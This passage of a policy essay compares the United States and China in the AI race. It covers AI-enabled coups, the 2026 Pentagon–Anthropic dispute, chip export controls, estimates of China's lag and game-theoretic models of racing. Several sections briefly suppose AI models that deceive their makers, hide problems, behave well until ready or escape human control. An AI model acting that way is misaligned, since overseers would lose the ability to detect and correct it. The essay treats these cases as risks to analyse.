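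A small group could seize power in Washington without a military coup. Wiblin (2025), in *AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an interview with Davidson, describes two other routes. A private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his office. The second route would be the hardest of the three to recognise, because the leader would start with a legitimate claim to be obeyed.

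Democracy could also fade without anyone plotting against it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century largely because they feared revolution. An elite whose robots do the work and police the streets would have much less to fear from people without the vote. It may still hold elections out of principle or habit, but it would no longer need them to prevent a revolution.

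These dangers reduce the difference between the two countries but do not remove it. Anyone who wanted to take over the United States would have to get past rival companies, fifty state governments, the courts and many armed officials who have sworn to defend the constitution. Xi already leads the Party, the state and the armed forces, so he would need AI only to make his position permanent. Davidson and colleagues also propose precautions that are easier to take where power is already divided. Governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, outside auditors could search models for secret loyalties, and AI companies could share their best systems with a range of institutions.

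### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought in public over whether a supplier may limit what the armed forces do with its AI. The dispute began with a strategy issued in January by Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defense). According to Defense One (2026), the strategy required officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

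Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts. But it would not let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

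Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He said the department had threatened to stop using Claude and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously kept for America's adversaries. He said it had also threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential.

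The government saw a company trying to overrule the armed forces. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell repeated that the department would accept only "all lawful use", and Trump wrote that Anthropic's selfishness was putting American lives at risk, according to an interview transcript from The Singju Post. Emil Michael, the under secretary for technology, later said that soldiers could worry less if no company could add its own views to their orders.

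In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department, although Amodei stressed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that they could still use it for everything else. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the first law covered sabotage and subversion by an adversary, not a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held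 that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop foreign saboteurs and that the ruling would force contractors to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

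In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a longer list than the two exceptions Anthropic has defended in public. According to Freedom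 Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon had kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

The government's argument is stronger than it may first appear, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company that decides which orders an army can carry out has a lot of power. The department also asked only for lawful uses. However, Congress wrote most surveillance law before software could read everything the government can legally collect, so a lawful use could still be frightening. The officials who decide what is lawful are also often the ones who want to use the system.

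A coup would be illegal, so a model could in principle accept every lawful order and still refuse to help carry out a coup. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse such help in its constitution. But if the ruling stands, a supplier that trains its model to refuse anything the Pentagon wants it to do risks losing its defence business. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which the former officials made a similar point. Suppliers now have a reason to offer the army a more obedient AI, which a would-be dictator would also want.

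Even so, it is hard to imagine a Chinese company suing the People's Liberation Army, winning in one court and narrowly losing in another. On 19 November, with the dispute unresolved, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. In 2026, American institutions could still restrain the government, or at least make it justify itself in court. A government that has its own superintelligence and no longer needs Anthropic, the judges or the contractors would be harder to restrain.

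### People who can vote in neither country

About four in five people live outside both China and the United States, and American democracy would protect them less than it protects Americans. In the nineteenth century, Britain extended the vote to more of its own people while ruling India without Indians' consent. A democratic America with no rivals could treat foreigners similarly.

A foreigner still has some reasons to prefer a future controlled from Washington. The United States turns close to a million immigrants into citizens each year, while China accepts hardly any who lack Chinese ancestry. The United States has also often changed who it counts as part of the nation, and it may do so again. An American in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* adds that "America First" is at least controversial among American intellectuals, while in his limited experience people in China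 are puzzled that a country would have any other policy.

Opinion polls suggest that most people outside China and the United States would rather have neither in control. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the typical country, just over half trusted the European Union, a little over a third trusted the United States and about a quarter trusted China. Gallup has found that more people worldwide disapprove than approve of American leadership, and likewise of Chinese leadership. These polls measure attitudes to something much milder than control of the future, since a person might trust Washington to regulate chatbots and be horrified at the idea of it ruling the world. They do show that the case for an American lead, which can seem obvious in Washington, doesn't persuade most of the people who would have to live with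 the result.

### Which government would stop an AI it could not control

So far the comparison has assumed that the AI obeys. If it might not, China could have an advantage, because a party obsessed with its own power may be quick to shut down an AI that threatens it. Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, argued along these lines on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The Party distrusts anything that can organise without its permission, including churches, trade unions and rich businessmen. It might see a similar threat in advanced AI, which Amodei describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre. The Party also already has people inside the companies who could order a shutdown.

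The American government is less used to telling companies what to do than the Chinese government is. It might act only after a scandal, such as leaked evidence that a model had been deceiving its makers. Companies' voluntary promises are not a reliable substitute for regulation. Anthropic, for example, had pledged to stop training more powerful systems if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in early 2026. In polls, Americans say they are wary of AI, so a politician could win votes by slowing it down. But American politicians also want to beat China, and the AI may already have escaped human control by the time voters insist on a slowdown.

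The Party's fear is a safeguard only if someone tells the Party about the danger. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist because Mao wanted to hear about them, and the state then took grain that people needed to survive. In early 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about a new illness. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai notices that a model is hiding something. She can report it to her manager, but his career depends on the project and he may do nothing. If she then goes to a newspaper, she could end up in prison, whereas an engineer in San Francisco would risk her job and perhaps a lawsuit.

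The United States also has more people looking for the problem. Participants in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ask where China's independent testing groups are, and why its companies have not published safety plans as detailed as those of their American competitors. One participant cites a 2024 report by the organisation Concordia AI, which shows that some Chinese experts do discuss the risk of human extinction, but the debate is much quieter in China than in the United States.

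The Party would probably act faster once convinced that an AI was dangerous, but Americans would be more likely to discover the danger in time. An AI that caused an obvious accident would therefore be easier to stop in China. One that behaved well until it was ready would be more dangerous there, because the first signs would be small and somebody fairly junior would have to report them. Either government would be slower to stop if it thought the other was about to catch up.

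### Governing well and giving up power

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is which government is better today, and people who care about political freedom usually find it fairly easy to answer. American institutions have serious faults, but the United States has no equivalent of what the Chinese Communist Party did in Xinjiang, and Americans can openly criticize their government when it behaves badly.

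Which government would use absolute power better is much harder to say, because the institutions that make America preferable would by then have stopped working. Nobody can hold absolute power under the US constitution, so an American who had it would have broken the law to get it or persuaded others to stop enforcing it. People who do such things are unlikely to be especially gentle. A Chinese leader could reach the same position without breaking any of the Party's rules. The ruler's character might then matter more than his nationality. One could imagine some Americans and some Chinese ruling kindly, but both countries also have plenty of people who shouldn't be trusted with even a little power.

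The United States has a stronger record of leaders giving up power, an advantage that does not depend on Americans being kinder. Losing presidents have handed the government to their opponents since 1801, although Trump tried to overturn his defeat in 2020. The Chinese Communist Party has never handed national power to anyone outside it. Taiwan's ruling party did let its opponents compete and eventually win, but it faced protests at home and depended on American support. A winner of the AI race with an obedient AI and no foreign rivals would face no such pressure. The American practice of leaving office would be most useful before anyone had a decisive lead, while Congress, the courts and other countries could still insist on rules about who may give the AI orders and when that authority ends.

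## Who is ahead and whether China is racing

The sixth claim is that trying to be first changes who wins, and that this is worth the loss in safety. Whether that is true depends partly on how large the American lead is and whether China is trying to overtake it. A country has time to stop and fix problems if it is years ahead or if its rival isn't racing.

Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the competition into compute, models and applications. Companies use compute (chips and computing time) to train models. They and their customers build the models into applications, from search engines to factories and weapons. The United States has a large lead in compute and a smaller one in models, while China may be ahead in some applications.

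### Chips and money

Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, an advantage he thought was worth one to two years of progress. He also cited projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China that year. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, it would add about ten times as much. These ratios are rough because the amount of smuggling can only be estimated.

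According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), Stanford University's latest AI Index puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion and counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. But private investment is a poor guide to what China could spend. Alexander notes that DeepSeek has little access to venture capital, and that the government would have to lead any Chinese building programme on the American scale.

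Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, a figure it calls speculative. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, with about a sixteenth as many. Its model still scored only about five points lower on Epoch's index, a gap of roughly four months at the recent American pace of progress. A company that comes later can use methods that others have already worked out, so it can come close with far fewer chips.

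### How many months behind

Several organisations have estimated how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI compares the two countries directly, and in a separate analysis it compares open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an estimate for hacking, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. DeepSeek's own estimate is quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave another in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, after Moonshot released that model in July 2026.

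| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, before Kimi K3 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CFR, quoting DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
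| The Decoder, citing UK AISI | Open-weight models in hacking | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 5 |

Some people think even these figures are too high. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best public American models at designing web pages. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China "has caught up in frontier AI". In July, K3 ranked third on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, just behind two American models. By late September it was well behind again, scoring 44 points to 58 for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5.

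Part of the disagreement is about how to measure China's lag. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the January model, which it beat, and at least two months behind the July model, which it has not matched. If American scores rose steadily, they reached 110 in April, so the lag is five months. The blogger scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the last.

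The lag also depends on when it is measured. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about 145 in July 2025, four months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144. DeepSeek's V3.2 also scored about 145 when it came out in December, but by then the lag was eight months. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models in 2026 is four months, with a gap of eight points. At the recent American pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months, so by that measure the lead is almost twice as long as Epoch's average.

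The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that outsiders could not prepare for. In one of these, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's model passed 44% of the checks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 78%. On a public set of mathematics problems, they scored 97% and 100%. The gap may be smaller there because DeepSeek trained its model on similar questions, but the public problems have also become too easy to separate good models.

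CAISI combines the results by estimating a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model, so that solving a hard task counts for more. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving. That difference is much larger than the 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models in the AI Index, though the two figures come from different tests.

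Results in one subject may not carry over to another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which K3 had to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On another test, with 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, and the best models did so about 20 times. Even within hacking, the gap depends on the kind of test. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that an earlier UK AISI study of open-weight models found a smaller gap on narrow hacking tasks than elsewhere. He suspects that these models look strong on familiar tests but cope less well with new problems.

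American companies also have models they haven't released. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) notes that the July rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos for this reason. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online discussion, one commenter argues that a race to build self-improving AI depends on the best model inside a company, whether or not customers can use it. Anthropic had Mythos by February 2026, but Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. He puts the real gap between American and Chinese models at about six months. CFR suggests that the gap may be growing, because American companies use their own AI to develop the next generation.

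### Copying American models

A Chinese company can shorten its lag by copying a stronger model, a practice called distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to answer the same way. This takes much less trial and error than working out how to produce good answers from scratch. The company needs only a customer's access to the stronger model, so guarding the building where that model runs does not prevent distillation.

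Moonshot's success in July brought accusations of intellectual property theft, according to DW. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, thinks Moonshot clearly copied from Claude, but that copying explains nowhere near all of K3's ability. K3 is unusually large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and he would expect a model that size to be good. An unofficial estimate of its score on Epoch's index put it exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so K3 may have been ordinary progress rather than the sudden leap many people took it for.

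The Decoder suggests that copying might explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking. That is possible, since the public versions of American models block many hacking requests, so a copier would have few good answers to learn from. But Z.ai works under the same conditions, and its GLM-5.2 was closer to American models in hacking than it was overall.

Copying can keep a company close behind the leader, but it helps much less once there is nobody ahead to copy. This is a reason to doubt both that the United States can build a lead of several years and that China can easily overtake it. American companies could lengthen their lead by keeping their best models to themselves, but they would lose the sales.

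### Robots and factories

Alexander thinks China is most likely to win in applications. It already surpasses the United States in most advanced manufacturing, and its government can more easily override worries about jobs or copyright. The AI Index also puts China ahead in robots. But robots succeeded at only 12% of the real-world tasks the Index reports, so they are far from replacing workers or soldiers.

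Rohit Krishnan (not the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan) disagrees about software. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he says DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are worse products than their models' abilities would suggest, because American companies do more to make theirs pleasant to use. If takeoff is slow, these differences could matter more than a few months' lag in models. In a very fast takeoff, a country behind in robots could have a superintelligence design better ones, though it would still need factories to build them.

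### How the chip controls work

The United States tries to preserve its lead in compute through export controls. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to China. The rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology.

The first US export rules, issued in October 2022, judged chips partly by how fast they could exchange data, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that test a year later with one based on a chip's performance relative to its size, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop dealers passing chips on to China.

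Chinese companies could still rent access to AI chips they couldn't buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia alone had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

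In its last days, the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, with exemptions for close allies and small orders. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Nvidia said the limits would do nothing for American security. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce them. That September it extended existing restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, but suspended this rule for a year after trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

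A larger concession followed in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was much better than anything Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China until then, though it was not Nvidia's best chip. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, as they had with a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. When Nvidia forecast its revenue in August 2026, it assumed no sales to Chinese data centres, according to the website HotHardware.

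The government then restricted renting chips to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a Chinese-owned company with more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts renting them to such a company (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too, unless the customer is American. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to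 get permission.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that capacity, 750 chips would do 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. By Epoch's estimates, they could train Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over five months, but GPT-5 would take about seven years. The rule should therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place to train a model as large as the best American ones. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could apparently still rent smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected places and use them to serve its customers.

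The rule's legal basis looks weak. BIS previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller doesn't ship anything to the customer. It now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS also said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this statement as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

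### Safety rules and chip sales

Alexander used the lead in compute to test the argument that safety regulation would let China win the race. The bills he considered would make the largest companies publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, one thousandth of the lowest likely budget for training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the total closer to 1% of that budget. He added another 1% for later demands. If such rules raised training costs by 2%, a tenfold lead would fall to about 9.8 times.

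Alexander then compared this with selling advanced chips to China. By the Institute for Progress's figures, large sales would cut the American advantage in new computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. He found it odd that some officials, such as David Sacks, warned that safety rules would make America lose the race but also wanted to relax the chip controls.

These losses are easier to compare in days and months. If a tenfold lead in compute puts a country *T* months ahead, a lead of *r* to one puts it *T* × log₁₀ *r* months ahead. Alexander estimates that a tenfold lead amounts to one to two years, so *T* is between 12 and 24. The safety rules would then shorten the lead by three to six days, and a fall in the ratio from ten to two would shorten it by eight to seventeen months. The latter figure exaggerates the immediate effect of chip sales, because the smaller ratio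 applies only to new chips. If the United States had ten units of compute and China one, and they added ten and five in a year, the overall ratio would be 3.3, not 2. That would still shorten the lead by six to twelve months.

Krishnan agrees about the chips but not about the cost of the rules. He says Facebook's 2,000 lawyers make up only 2.5% of its staff but slow the business down by much more than that. Safety rules could do the same, since researchers might have to wait for approval before trying something, and the most impatient might work elsewhere. Regulations also tend to multiply once somebody has a job enforcing them. He doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down or how much harm they prevent, so his example shows only that the 2% could be much too low.

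The rules' effect on the lead is better measured by delay. If they held up every new model by a month, they would shorten the lead by a month, however little the paperwork cost. That is far more than Alexander's few days, but still less than large chip sales would shorten it on his figures. A month would also matter more now than when he wrote, because he thought the United States was one to two years ahead, and most of the 2026 estimates are between three and eight months. If the lead is four months, a one-month delay would remove a quarter of it.

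Other parts of the post are also out of date. Alexander wrote that "cooler heads" had so far prevented direct chip sales, but the government has since approved the H200. The projections for 2026 came before that approval and the new limits on renting. He also put the start of serious export controls in 2023, though the first rules came in 2022. He didn't foresee that permission to sell might change little because China was reluctant to buy.

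### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence first

Two countries can compete fiercely over AI without racing to superintelligence. A government in such a race would sacrifice money, safety or independence from foreign suppliers to build superintelligence before its rival. By that standard, the evidence that China's government is racing is weak.

Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". In his account, the government expects to take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then it will accept somewhat worse models, smuggle chips, borrow American advances and put AI to use in factories, schools and drones. He argues that a government that believed in superintelligence would not be so relaxed about the United States getting there a year or two earlier. He bases this account mostly on personal conversations, but official policy is broadly consistent with it. The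 State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI use, including that AI devices and software agents reach more than 90% of their potential market by 2030. In 2024 the state set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), nearly six times the size of the fund it created for AI companies the following year.

Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips is harder to reconcile with a race. If it thought that superintelligence might arrive within three years and settle who ruled the world, it would presumably buy every H200 it could get. Instead it protected the market for Chinese chips. It may have had other reasons to refuse the American ones, such as fear that they contained tracking devices. Refusing them could also make sense in a longer race. Alexander expects China to have more compute than the United States soon after 2035, because China is better at building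 factories and power stations. So the refusals suggest that Beijing isn't rushing to build superintelligence now, but it may still want to win.

Chinese companies also publish many of their best models. A country that hoped to turn a small lead into domination would have good reason to keep its best models secret. Publishing can help a company win customers and help a country get others to depend on its technology.

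ÓhÉigeartaigh's view that the race is largely a fiction fits cases like Altman's apparent sales pitch about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes ÓhÉigeartaigh as granting that AI might one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. The race could also become real if American speeches about dominating China convince Chinese leaders that they need to compete.

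The best evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he believes in superintelligence. These statements are as hard to interpret as similar ones from companies in California, because they help companies hire and raise money. But both companies have spent years on expensive research, and Krishnan thinks it matters that believers run some of China's top laboratories. Alexander replies that companies have less influence over the government in China than in the United States, and that DeepSeek has much less money than its American rivals.

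The Chinese government has also started to treat AI researchers as a strategic asset. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials reportedly feared the visitors would reveal secrets or American authorities would detain them. Both fears make sense whether China is racing to build advanced AI or only protecting a valuable industry.

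Krishnan calls China's disbelief in AGI "an unstable parameter". The Party has often moved huge amounts of money into industries after deciding they were important, as with solar panels and electric cars. If a breakthrough made superintelligence look close, Beijing could change its mind within months. It is less certain that China could catch up, because the government could order new data centres immediately but couldn't get the chips for them as quickly.

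### Signs that China had started to race

The clearest sign that China is racing would be a large diversion of computing power. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and others now compete, and many of their chips serve customers. If the government moved most of those chips into one project, or ordered companies to put training ahead of paying users, it would be giving up revenue to reach more capable AI sooner. A surge in purchases of foreign chips, after years of pressure to buy Chinese ones, would be similar evidence, as would enormous state-funded data centres for a single developer. Satellites could probably see such data centres, which would need power stations to match.

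Chinese companies might also stop publishing their best models and release only older ones. This would be weaker evidence, since a company may want to charge for its work, and Alibaba already offers some models only as a paid service. The evidence would be stronger if several companies stopped at about the same time and their leading researchers also stopped publishing papers. New travel restrictions or patriotic speeches would mean less, because they require little of the government and have other explanations. The AI talks that followed the two countries' 2026 summits don't prove restraint either, since a government can negotiate and race at the same time.

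Some of these signs could appear for defensive reasons. After the American rule of November 2026, for example, Chinese companies that can no longer rent as many chips in Malaysia may concentrate those they have at home, and American observers might mistake this for the start of a race. Observers would need to know how the companies were using the chips to tell the difference. If the companies were mostly using them to answer questions from customers who used to connect to Malaysia, little would have changed. A sharp increase in the share used to train one very large model or to automate AI research would be alarming.

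## How racing changes the risk of losing control

A country that got ahead by racing would still have to control the AI it built. The second half of the sixth claim is that the gain in speed is worth the loss in safety. Nobody has measured the gain or the loss. Mathematical models can't measure them either, but they show which assumptions make racing look sensible or reckless.

### Trading safety for speed

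*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

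A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, but its AI would succeed only with that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

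*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, its safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The technology is the same in both cases, so the extra 30 percentage points of risk in the first come only from the teams being more afraid of each other.

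Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the *e* in this calculation is the runner-up's. The leader cuts its safety because a frightened runner-up would otherwise take risks to overtake it. If the United States is ahead, the safety of American AI depends partly on how much Beijing fears an American victory. American speeches about dominating China would make American AI more dangerous, and a believable promise to share the benefits would make it safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study such a promise by AI companies.

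The model also has a surprising result about information. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than willingness to take risks. Setting μ at 2 and enmity at 1 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
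| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety, and it risks disaster in races it would have won anyway. Once the teams know they are close, the leader has to cut safety too. Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. But when teams know only their own capability, only weak teams gamble on safety, so if μ is large enough, adding teams can reduce the danger by making a weak winner less likely. If μ and enmity are both low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

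The United States and China are closest to the last row of the table, because outsiders test most of their AI models within weeks of release. Both governments know that the American lead is a matter of months, and the model of the race predicts the least caution in that situation.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the teams in the 2013 model choose once and never react to one another. In its own model, firms decide how far to push the technology before stopping. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the other will give up first. The teams in the 2013 model were safer knowing less about their rivals, because learning that a rival was close could tempt them to cut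 corners. In the newer model, a lack of information keeps firms racing, because learning that a rival had stopped could allow a firm to stop as well.

Amodei's call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier" prompted *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two AI firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Disaster becomes possible when their AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race, and no stable arrangement keeps both slow permanently. If the danger is moderate, racing and going slowly can both be stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes going slowly easier to sustain.

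*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three American-style companies, using numbers mostly borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With the same limit on the computing power each spends on making AI more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

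Gan assumes the 75% and treats it as the top of a range, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't predictions. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace without any rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. But in practice they would publish late and withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

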